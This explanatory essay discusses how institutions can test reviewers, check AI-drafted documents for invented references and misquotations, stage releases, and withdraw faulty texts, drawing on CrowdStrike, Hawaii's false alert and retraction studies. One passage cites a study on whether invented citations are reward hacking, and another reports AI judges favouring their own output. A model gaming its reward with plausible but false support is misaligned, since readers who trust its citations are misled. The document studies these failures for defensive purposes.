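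Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and concedes that nobody knows how closely such errors match those in real papers. Seven of the 100, all omissions, were missed by every system. Two of the human studies above also included omissions. Testing people only with wrong digits, just because those are easy to plant, would be a mistake. A regulator could start with the kinds of mistakes it has had to correct in the past.

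If reviewers miss the planted error in a test copy, they will have approved a false safety notice that could then be published. The publishing system should therefore mark each test copy in a way reviewers can't see and block it from being scheduled, even if they approve it. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Knowing this may make them read more closely, and it gives someone who has read fifty clean notices some reason to think the next one might contain an error.

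Two reviewers working separately make it possible to estimate roughly how many errors remain in a draft without planting any, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a long report, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors on the first reviewer's list, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. If both tend to find the same easy errors, the true number left will be higher, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

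Measurement would also help settle how many documents one person should review in a day. Workload and interruptions are among the main reasons nurses skip double-checks, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day, and that fatigue contributes to errors under these conditions. Neither source gives a safe number, and a single number is unlikely to suit both a two-line notice and a court opinion. A regulator could plant the same kinds of error in quiet and busy weeks, and set the limit where the catch rate starts to fall.

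The institution should not use reviewers' test scores to decide pay or dismissal. If a reviewer can lose her job over a bad month, she will put her effort into spotting which documents are tests.

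## Can automated checks carry part of the gate?

An automated check applies the same test to the fiftieth notice as to the first and costs very little to run, which is attractive to an institution whose reviewers are tired or outnumbered. But it can only find errors by comparing the draft with a reference, and bad advice may not conflict with anything on file.

Any check has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. Staff will soon notice the false alarms, though developers tend to advertise the catch rate.

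### Blank fields and leftover prompts

The simplest checks need only the draft. For the pump notice, a program would reject a file that had no serial numbers or no telephone number for questions. It would also search for text that the model or its user left behind, such as "[insert hospital name]" or an offer to make the notice shorter. A search for fixed phrases misses only those that nobody thought to list. False alarms, such as guidance on chatbots that deliberately quotes a listed phrase, are rare and easy to settle.

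A required field can make a draft worse because a model may invent something to fill it. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. A form for safety notices should therefore accept "not known" as an answer, and notices with that answer should go to a person.

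### Looking up the source

To check a reference, a program splits it into title, authors, year and identifier, looks for the work in a catalogue, and compares the details. The comparison matters because many bad references describe real works wrongly. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) traced 252 of 423 bad references to one real work each. In 185 of those, only the authors were wrong, so a program that searched for the title alone would have passed them.

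Tong and colleagues also tested their own checker, CiteAnchor, on 467 bad references and 2,889 good ones. The test set and the last two rows of this table both come from the developers of CiteAudit, an earlier checker.

| Checker | Bad references missed | Good references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without looking anything up | 347 (74%) | 54 (2%) |
| CiteAnchor, using GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 (19%) | 54 (2%) |
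| CiteAudit, using GPT-5.6 Luna | 106 (23%) | 120 (4%) |
| CiteAudit, using Gemini 3 Flash | 23 (5%) | 149 (5%) |
| GPTZero | 129 (28%) | 1,358 (47%) |

GPTZero's false-alarm rate calls for some caution about its count of altered references in KPMG's report. But that rate comes from the developers of a competing tool, and GPTZero has flagged a far smaller share of citations elsewhere. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, GPTZero flagged only 9,000 of 700,000 citations for manual checking, or 1.3% of all citations, good and bad. An institution should test any checker on its own documents before relying on a published rate.

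False alarms occur partly because catalogues have gaps, and partly because the early and final versions of a paper can have different years. Checking against a complete list avoids most of them. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of AI answers about Thai law, looks up every cited section in a collection of statutes and leaves out any citation that can't be confirmed or refuted there. A regulator's register of approved pumps should work equally well.

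The program must find the source's own record, because a mention elsewhere is weak evidence that the source exists. Some court decisions now cite cases that don't exist, and the legal database Lexis is adding a notice about "unverifiable citations" to those decisions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A web search for an invented case could return one of these decisions and make the case seem real.

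Some invented references are easy to prevent. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary whose authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of identifiers from PubMed, a medical database, into formatted references. Most of the resulting references do not appear in public databases, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Ordinary reference software could have formatted the list without inventing anything, because each identifier leads to one record.

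### How often models still invent references

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". It probably refers to a Stanford University study published that month, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding, from 2023, was that 55% of ChatGPT's references were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some models still did.

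*NitiBench+* supports the same conclusion. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, working from memory, invented 3 of the 3,995 sections of Thai law it cited. At that rate, a ministry that issued 1,000 documents with ten citations each would still release seven or eight invented citations if nobody checked them.

Other results are much worse. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference 35.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer more than half the time, which was often the right response, but invented 21.3% of the references it gave.

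This task was harder because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference had itself been fabricated, so there may have been no real paper that fitted. The newest of the 26 models also dated from May 2026, four months before the newest that Queen and Zou tested. Still, an officer who writes a paragraph and then tells a model to "add a source" is setting much the same task. It would be safer to ask the model to find sources first and then write only what they support.

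The rate of invented citations also depends on the model. A hospital or military staff that can't send its data outside may run a small model on its own computers. In *NitiBench+*, one family of small models built for Thai invented between 2.0% and 23.8% of the sections they cited. Topaz and colleagues likewise found that each developer's smallest model produced the fewest references they could verify. But two DeepSeek models that anyone can download invented none or almost none of the sections they cited in *NitiBench+*, so an institution can run a model locally without accepting a high rate.

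*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) argues that the problem is not fading, and cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving material invented by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also relies on an experiment from *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, in which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher share than the best earlier model. But GPT-5.1 is now old, and the court totals can rise while the newest models improve, because more people are using AI and many use older or cheaper models. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, says that almost all invented references come from general chatbots that don't look sources up.

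It is also unclear why the rate has fallen. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests the idea that training rewards models for answers that look well supported, in which case making models larger would not solve the problem. Institutions can check references without knowing the cause. Looking up a reference takes so little effort that it is worth doing even at a rate of three fabrications in 4,000, and screening elsewhere has been poor. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented citations, and that moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them.

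### Quotations and claims

Once a program has the source, it can search the text for the quoted words. Liu and colleagues tested this and other checks on 1,300 legal excerpts, mostly from appeal briefs that lawyers filed before AI drafting was common. They had inserted five kinds of error. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of the errors in which the name and the citation pointed to different cases. It also caught 82.6% of the misquotations, the kind of error that got through in Judge Neals's chambers when the draft wasn't given the usual citation check.

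Wrong page numbers were the exception, at 18.2%, because free databases often lack the official pagination. A better model won't fix that without access to the official page numbers.

A text comparison should find more than 82.6% of misquotations when the institution has the source, because a single changed word breaks the match. It will also flag properly shortened quotations and scanned sources in which the software misread a letter. The author can settle most of these alarms in under a minute by comparing the two passages.

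Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. The two may share no wording, so a language model has to read both and judge. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught 84.0% of the cases in which a brief misrepresented what a court had decided. They give no false-alarm rate, which makes that figure difficult to use, since a checker that flagged every claim would catch 100%. In the CiteAudit test, GPT-5.2 caught 78% of the bad references but also flagged 48% of the good ones.

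How an institution puts the question to a model makes a large difference. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 research questions that nobody had answered. Asked directly whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6-Astra identified 98% of them as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models also overstated what related papers had established, though they identified most of these overstatements when asked separately to check the full texts. When Zyskind had a program assemble the answers from the separate judgments, the share that said plainly that the question was unstudied rose from 8% to 95%.

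A checker for the pump notice should therefore compare one sentence with one passage at a time. "Does this paragraph of the manufacturer's report give 48000 as the last affected serial number?" is a better question than "Is this notice accurate?"

Drafts from specialist research tools need the same checks. *Commit or Abstain?* describes an October 2026 case in which a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

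### Proofs and proposals

A claim may match its source and still lead to a bad conclusion. Mathematics is the one field where a program can check the whole argument. When a proof is written in Lean, a small core program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Fluent prose doesn't affect the result. A sign error like the one behind OpenAI's three withdrawals would make the check fail at the faulty step.

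A person still has to check that the theorem says what its author meant. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who overlooks this can prove a theorem correctly but misunderstand what it says. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far quicker than reading the proof, though, and the reader can give them full attention.

Some institutional documents contain parts that resemble a proof, though few resemble one as a whole. A benefits office can write its payment rules as a program and recalculate the sum in each decision letter from the claimant's recorded income and rent. If the two sums differ, the letter should not go out. The program can't detect that the recorded rent is a year out of date, so somebody has to check the inputs, just as somebody has to read the theorem.

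There are no such rules for deciding whether hospitals should take a pump out of service. The best an institution can do in that case is compare a model's judgment with that of experts, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did for AI safety research in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and experienced researchers score them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised the scores. The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart.

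The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Random guessing would get 50%, and with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

These same kinds of models can write long proofs, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Part of the difficulty is that there is little to compare a judgment with. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they talked to each other. TASTE also measures whether a model shares experts' preferences, which may be wrong, and nobody knows how well its results carry over to safety notices or court opinions. Still, the results give an institution good reason to test an AI reviewer on the institution's own documents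 before trusting its verdicts.

### When two checks miss the same errors

An institution may try to make up for imperfect checks by running several. Suppose it produces 1,000 documents and 50 contain a serious error. A first check catches 60% of these, leaving 20. A second check that also catches 60%, independently of the first, leaves 8.

Now suppose the second check catches only a fifth of the errors the first one missed, so it finds 4 more and leaves 16. Tested alone, it could still catch 30 of the original 50, but the first check would already have found 26 of those. If each check wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound documents and their false alarms are unrelated, the second check holds up about 45 more sound documents to find those 4 errors.

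A model that checks its own draft could easily miss its own errors. If it misread a table in the manufacturer's report while writing the notice, it may misread the table again. Another model from the same company was probably trained on much the same text, so it may accept the same false sentence. AI judges also tend to favour their own output. Queen and Zou retested 50 findings, and this tendency was one of only three that had grown stronger.

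AI reviewers can all miss the same errors, as they did with seven omissions in Litvak's test. A person who reads the document after an automated check may not find such errors either.

However, Zyskind's models recognised most overstatements once they had the full papers. GPT-5.6 Luna missed 74% of bad references when it relied on memory, but 19% when CiteAnchor gave it catalogue records and a fixed procedure. This suggests that an institution gains more from giving a checker new evidence than from buying a second model to reread the draft without new evidence.

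An institution needs to know how many of one check's misses a particular second check would catch, which none of these studies measures. It can find out by planting errors, as it would to test its reviewers. If the first check misses 40 of 100 planted errors, staff can run the second on those 40. Catching 24 would mean that the checks miss errors independently, whereas catching 8 would put the institution in the worse of the two cases above.

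### Which checks should block release

A program should block a document if a failed check nearly always means a real fault, or if the author can clear a false alarm in a minute or two. It should therefore block documents with blank fields, leftover prompts, laws or pump models that don't appear in a complete register, sums that differ from a recalculation, quotations that don't match a stored source, or results whose Lean proofs fail.

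References to the wider literature are different, because small false-alarm rates add up over a long report. CiteAnchor flags about 1.9% of good references, so in a report with 45 references, all of them good, it has a 57% chance of flagging at least one if its mistakes are independent. At the 5.2% rate of CiteAudit's best version, the chance is 91%. If every flag meant rejection, most good reports would fail, and staff would soon be using the emergency override.

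Academic publishers generally have a person review flagged references. According to Nature (2026), the automated checks at Frontiers, a large journal publisher, flag about 5% of manuscripts, some of which turn out to have no real problem. An institution could be stricter by holding the report until someone has opened each flagged reference and recorded what it says, which takes minutes when there are only a few.

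Automated checks on whether a source supports a claim should only direct the reviewer's attention, at least until someone measures how often they raise false alarms on similar documents. The system can list the flagged sentences first, each beside the passage it cites. The reviewer still has to read the other sentences, because a check that misses one misrepresentation in six can leave errors unflagged.

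The human reviewer should not see a model's overall verdict on a draft until the model has judged that institution's own documents more accurately than chance. Radiologists who saw a wrong rating beside a mammogram became much less accurate, and a confident score from a model could affect the reviewer in the same way.

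## Can a document be released in stages or taken back?

Some errors will get past both the reviewers and the programs. The harm they do depends on how many people receive the document before somebody notices, and on whether the institution can reach those people afterwards. Supporters of light gates rely on keeping that number small and being able to reach the recipients.

Software companies have the most experience of staged release, and CrowdStrike, an American security company, has published a detailed account of what happened when it skipped staging. The faulty update it sent out on 19 July 2024 affected about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The reasons it spread so far also apply to documents, although the incident isn't evidence about AI drafting, because people wrote the update and only computers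 processed it.

### The update that CrowdStrike did not stage

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company releases each new version in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sends out small files of rules that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes these files as settings, not code, and the company did not release them in stages. It sent out 10 to 12 a day, each to all customers in one session, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

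CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied values for only 20 of them. Nobody noticed, because the sensor doesn't look up a field's value when the rule has a wildcard there, meaning that any value will do. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21, and so did the four rules of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

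Before release, CrowdStrike checked the rule with a program that compared it with the written definition, which had 21 fields, but not with what the sensor supplied. The company also drew confidence from a stress test in March and the success of the four earlier rules. These were weak evidence because none of them had depended on field 21.

A run of good documents can mislead an institution in the same way. Suppose the device regulator's first four battery notices covered every pump of a model, so the serial-number field contained only "all". The fifth notice covers only some pumps. The first four notices are no evidence that the officer, the language model or the reviewer will get a serial number right.

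If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Those crashes would still have disrupted people's work, but they would have been easy to notice, and the company would have had strong reason to stop the release.

Rolling back the file helped much less than a staged release would have. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, and computers that connected after that were fine. A computer that had already crashed still had the faulty file on its disk. Because the sensor loads early in the Windows start-up process, the computer could crash again before it fetched a good file. Somebody had to start it in safe mode, a stripped-down way of running Windows, and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Automated repair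 became available on 22 July, according to Meyers's testimony to Congress (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024), and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

CrowdStrike now releases each new rule to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups of customers, waiting at each stage to collect data from the machines. Customers can choose whether to be among the first, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). The automated tests put a specific value in every field, and the sensor checks the length of its list before reading from it. Symantec, another security company, started releasing updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed its customers' computers in 2007, as a congressman reminded CrowdStrike at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2024.

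An institution should review which of its releases it considers too minor to stage. A hospital group might try a new prescribing manual on two wards for a month, then email an amended dose table to every ward as soon as a pharmacist saves it, even though nurses act on the table.

### How many early readers it takes

Suppose each early reader of a document has a 1% chance of spotting and reporting a particular error. The chance that none of 100 readers reports it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the institution has about a 63% chance of hearing about it. Reaching 95% would take about 300 readers. If the document is meant for 10,000 people, and the institution waits for reports from the first 100 before sending it to the rest, the average number who receive the error falls from 10,000 to about 3,700.

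If ten readers each have a 20% chance of catching an error, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will, which is higher than for the hundred readers. The regulator should therefore choose early readers for what they can check. Ten hospital engineers who have the pump and the manufacturer's letter are more likely to catch an error than a hundred ward managers.

The calculation also assumes that readers could find every error. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of spotting half of the errors and no chance of spotting the other half, because the facts are in a file that only the institution holds. The average chance per reader is still 1%, but 100 readers now find an error only 43% of the time, and adding more readers can never raise that above 50%. The errors they could not spot would include a wrong figure from an unpublished inspection, or a wrong serial number if none of the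 early hospitals owns a pump in the missing range.

Silence from ten hospitals may mean that the notice is right or that nobody has opened it, so the regulator shouldn't move to the next stage just because a day has passed. It could ask each early hospital to report how many affected pumps it found. If the hospitals own 300 of these pumps and report only a handful as affected, but the manufacturer expected most of the pumps to have the fault, somebody should reread the notice before it goes any further.

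### Court drafts, consultations and embargoes

A court can show its draft to the parties before it rules. Many trial courts in California already publish tentative rulings shortly before a hearing, where the lawyers can argue against them. The parties are about as well equipped as anyone to find errors in a draft. Judge Neals's withdrawn opinion misquoted case law and, according to the letter that ABA Journal describes, also attributed statements to CorMedix and its chief executive that nobody had alleged they made. A program that checks case citations would have missed those statements, but the company's lawyers could have recognised them as wrong at once. If chambers had sent both sides the draft on 30 June with a week to respond, they would probably have found the errors before the ruling took effect.

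The losing side could use the week to reargue the case. Lichtman's letter is a good model because it listed the errors and made clear that CorMedix was not asking the judge to reconsider the result. A court could accept only replies of that kind and set a page limit. It would also need a secrecy rule for cases like this one, where a draft could move a company's share price.

An emergency order leaves less time for an early look, though an hour might have been enough for the state's lawyers in Mississippi to point out that 11 of the named plaintiffs had never joined the case. People without lawyers would gain much less, because they might need a day with an adviser before they could say what was wrong.

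A consultation draft can bring in hundreds of expert readers, but they tend to comment on whether the policy is good, because the ministry usually asks about that. A ministry that also wants its facts checked should say so, publish its sources with the draft, and provide a separate form for factual errors. It should also expect some readers to act on the draft, since a manufacturer that believes a rule is coming may start redesigning its product the same week.

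Institutions send embargoed copies to journalists or specialists some hours early, on a promise not to publish before a set time. Some of these readers know the subject well, but they are mainly looking for a story. Adding recipients makes it more likely that someone will catch an error, but also that someone will leak the document. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 63%. An embargo therefore suits an annual report on hospital waiting times much better than a budget forecast.

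Limited internal circulation takes little effort and is comparatively secure. CrowdStrike does something similar when it tries new versions of its sensor on its own staff. The author's closest colleagues may share the author's assumptions, so the regulator would do well to send the pump notice to its telephone helpline first. Helpline staff are likely to ask what a hospital with no spare pumps should do, which the safety officer may not have considered.

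### When the first reader is the one harmed

For some documents, an error can harm even the first people to receive them, so a staged release doesn't make them safe. A benefits decision has only one reader, and if the sum is wrong, she can't pay the rent. The first platoon to receive a faulty order may already be moving when the error is found. A letter that tells a patient to take the wrong dose does its damage before the hospital reaches the second stage, however carefully that stage was planned.

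An institution can still phase in the system that produces such documents. Suppose a benefits office switches to a new model that will draft 20,000 decision letters. Caseworkers can recalculate the first batch by hand before sending any of it. If a new fault affects one letter in a hundred and a caseworker always recognises it, they need to check about 300 letters for a 95% chance of finding it. Claimants in that batch wait a few days longer but face less risk than later claimants, whereas in an ordinary staged release the first recipients face more. The office should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

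With warnings, the delay from a staged release can itself cause harm. While ten hospitals check the pump notice, all the others go on using pumps that may stop without an alarm. The first stage for a notice like this should last about an hour, and the regulator should phone the engineers instead of waiting for them to read their email.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

If staging fails or isn't possible, the institution has to take the document back. One of the fullest accounts of such an attempt concerns Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018. A person sent the alert from a template that people had written in advance, so AI had no part in it. The state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a proper correction, and most of the reasons for the delay would apply to any urgent document.

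*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation by a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how the alert began as a drill. A supervisor played the morning shift a recording that included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also, contrary to the script, "this is not a drill". One officer reported hearing only the second part. The officer picked the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software then displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the same prompt it displayed before a test, and the officer clicked yes. The FCC's investigators could not judge how credible the officer's account was, because the officer refused to speak to them.

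The alert went out at 8:07. The officer's own phone sounded a minute later, and by 8:09 the agency's director was telling the governor that the alert was false. At 8:12 the agency cancelled it, which stopped equipment from sending it again but did not remove it from anyone's screen or tell people they were safe. Withdrawing a GOV.UK page without emailing subscribers has much the same effect.

The agency first corrected the alert publicly on its Facebook and Twitter accounts at 8:20. The governor passed the correction on at 8:24, and has said he couldn't do so sooner because he did not know his Twitter password. Meanwhile, callers overwhelmed the agency's few staff, and saturated mobile networks made it hard for officials to reach each other, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

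Staff did not meet until 8:27 to discuss sending a correction to phones, televisions and radios, the same route the alert had taken. They wanted to agree with the federal emergency agency on which category of message to use. Once they got through to the agency, reaching agreement took 45 seconds. An official began writing the correction at 8:31, and it went out at 8:45.

The agency has since written a correction template, which should save most of those last 14 minutes. The template would do little to shorten the 18 minutes between the director's call to the governor and the meeting unless someone was also responsible for using it. The agency had no procedure for a false alert, so nobody had the job of starting a correction while everyone else answered the phones.

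Hawaii also adopted a two-person rule for both tests and real warnings, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). This would very likely have prevented the incident, because other officers in the room had heard the word "exercise" and knew there was no missile. Many second reviewers of documents don't have information that the first reviewer lacks. The FCC also recommended that more than one person confirm the wording of an alert and that agencies plan how to use social media, Connecticut Public (2018) reported. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the long delay.

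The agency had spent much of the previous year rehearsing missile alerts and refining its checklist, but it had never rehearsed retracting an alert.

### How long withdrawn texts stay in use

Hawaii's correction reached the same phones as the alert, and by evening probably few people were still in doubt. Documents that people file, quote and build on are much harder to take back. The best evidence comes from scientific papers that journals have retracted, or formally withdrawn, though most of it concerns papers written before AI drafting was common.

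*Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* covers 408 retracted papers and reports that 47.2% of their 5,693 citations came at least a year after the retraction. Some of those citations may discuss the retraction itself, so the share that relied on a withdrawn result is probably lower.

A retraction may not slow a paper's citations. Hugo Studd and three colleagues followed 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi, after reporting serious concerns about them to the journals. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) reports that journals had retracted 23 of the papers and attached some other notice to 79, while 70 had no notice. Citations followed much the same pattern whether or not a paper had a notice. But the notices appeared on average five years after publication,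 around the time citations were peaking. The study therefore gives little idea of how a notice would affect citations if it came within a day, as OpenAI's withdrawals did. Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, also doubts that results for one author's papers apply generally.

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence than citation counts of whether retracted research misled anyone. The researchers found 847 systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials, that had included at least one of 1,330 retracted clinical trials. When they recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted trials, 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance, and 8.4% changed direction, so that a treatment that had looked better than the alternative now looked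 worse, or the reverse. The reviews whose conclusions were most distorted had been used as evidence in 157 guideline documents for doctors.

Of those 847 reviews, 38.3% came out after a trial they used had already been retracted, so a check before publication could have found the retraction. The other 61.7% came out before any retraction, so someone would have had to alert the review teams afterward. Xu and colleagues found that most of the affected reviews were never corrected.

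Having many readers does not solve this. Wikipedia citations of retracted papers tend to stay up for years, even though any reader can edit the page, according to a study of 1,181 such citations described in Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Editors had added about a fifth of them after the retraction, without any warning.

Poor marking is part of the explanation. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* lists unclear labels, notices that are hard to find, and databases that fail to record the withdrawal. Labels on the papers themselves are common in some fields. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* found a watermark on 93.5% of 108 retracted papers. But readers who downloaded a paper before its retraction still have a copy without the watermark.

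Language models may spread withdrawn texts further. When researchers gave chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted, the answers were unreliable, according to a summary in Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*. If the device regulator lets a model search its old notices while drafting new ones, it should remove withdrawn notices from the searchable collection rather than rely on the model to recognise them.

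Court opinions can persist in the same way. Neals told Senator Grassley that chambers withdrew the CorMedix opinion as soon as it learned of the errors, "swiftly avoiding any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". By then, shareholders in another suit had already cited it. Their lawyers agreed to withdraw the citation after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors, ABA Journal reports. Neals may well be right that nobody suffered lasting harm, but once again that was because an opposing lawyer noticed errors.

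### Withdrawing the pump notice

When the hospital engineer phones the regulator at 11:20 about the serial numbers, the pump notice has been out for more than four hours. What happens next depends on preparations the regulator made weeks earlier.

The call has to reach a duty officer who has the authority to withdraw a notice on her own. She compares the notice with the manufacturer's report and sees that the engineer is right. If she couldn't settle the point within a few minutes, she should still post a warning that hospitals should not rely on the serial numbers while the regulator checks them. The warning might waste some of the hospitals' time, but without it a faulty pump could stay attached to a patient.

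She then opens a correction template with four blanks: what the notice got wrong, what is right, what to do now, and whom to call. The text might read: "Our 07:00 notice gave the last affected serial number as 48000. The correct number is 84000. If you returned any pump numbered 48001 to 84000 to use today, remove it now." The third sentence matters most, because a hospital that has already acted on the false notice needs an instruction as well as the correct number. The correction repeats the false figure so readers can tell whether they relied on it.

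A second person checks those three sentences against the manufacturer's report before they go out. The check takes a minute, and a correction written in a hurry can easily be wrong too, as Judge Wingate's replacement order was.

The correction should go first to everyone who received the notice, by the same route. To do this, the regulator needs a record of recipients, including anyone it asked to forward the notice. Suppose the list has 400 hospitals and 70% confirm within an hour that they have read the correction. The other 120 need a phone call. At five minutes a call, four people would take two and a half hours, so the regulator should start with the hospitals that own the most pumps. Without the list, it could only post the correction on its website, where some hospitals might not see it.

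Staff also have to deal with the copies. The regulator needs direct control over any service that stores copies of its pages. The OBR lacked this when its forecast leaked. The best way to prepare for printed copies, such as the sheet taped to the nurses' station, is to print on every notice a short web address where readers can check whether it is still current. An engineer about to return a pump to a ward might check, though few nurses will do so every morning.

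The regulator then has to find the documents that depend on the notice. It may have copied the serial numbers into a question-and-answer page, a translation and a monthly bulletin. Each notice should have its own reference number, and staff should record the link whenever they write a document that uses the notice, since nobody will reliably reconstruct the links later in a hurry. Hospitals will have local instructions based on the notice, and the regulator can use the correction to ask them to search for the reference number.

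None of this is difficult, but staff who have never done it will lose time over passwords and permissions, as Hawaii's officials did. The regulator should rehearse a withdrawal at least twice a year, at an inconvenient hour, and record the time from the first call to the first correction and how many recipients confirm within an hour. CrowdStrike has added rollback tests to its planned improvements. Rehearsals should run on a separate system that cannot contact real hospitals and looks different on the screen, because Hawaii's false alert started as a rehearsal on the live system.

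### Removing a text and keeping the record

A false notice left online can still mislead people. But if the regulator deletes it, a hospital that returned a pump to use at 09:30 can't show why it did so, and outsiders can't find out how serious the mistake was.

Courts have tended to remove faulty opinions. In the CorMedix case, the court ordered the clerk to take the opinion off the docket and gave no reason except that it had been entered in error, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025). The corrected opinion, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (Neals, 2025), runs to 60 pages and reaches the same result. It mentions the earlier version only in a footnote on the tenth page, saying that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it. Someone who had relied on the first version would not learn from the footnote which quotations were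 false.

The power to remove a text quietly can also be used on texts with nothing wrong in them. Affelt's *Paving Paradise* describes a case in which the parties to a settlement asked a judge to have LexisNexis and Westlaw delete decisions from five years of litigation. The judge agreed and the companies complied. One of the opinions discussed what someone must prove to show that a company knew about possible accidents. Later litigants could have used that opinion, and the arguments for deleting it are under seal.

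Legal databases now have a better method, but they started badly. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He attached one of the fake cases to his opinion as an example, with a watermark warning against citing it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the fake case anyway, with links from it to other fake cases. The watermark was a warning to human readers, and the software that loaded the text did not use it.

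Within days both companies had replaced the text with an image that people could read but that had no searchable text or links. They now keep invented citations in the opinions that discuss them, disable the links and put a warning at the top. By June 2026 other courts had cited the *Mata* opinion more than 260 times. Only one had cited the fake case, to describe the danger of citing fake cases. *Mata* is so notorious that few lawyers could have been fooled, so a fake in a less famous document might mislead more people. Still, the fake text has been public for three years with almost no sign of anyone relying on it.

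The regulator could do the same. The notice's web address would lead to the correction, with a dated explanation of the error and a link to an image of the original under a clear "withdrawn" label. The regulator would ask search engines to ignore the image, and would mark the record as withdrawn in a form that hospital systems and AI tools can read. It would also keep the exact original file so that an investigator could compare it with the version the head of device safety approved.

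Some originals can't stay on public view, such as a letter that contains a patient's records or a report that falsely accuses a named person of a crime. The institution can lock the file away and publish a short entry with the date, the reason for the withdrawal and a description of what was wrong. Someone other than the document's author should decide which originals to lock away, because an author can easily mistake embarrassment for a privacy concern.

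## When is a gate worth the delay?

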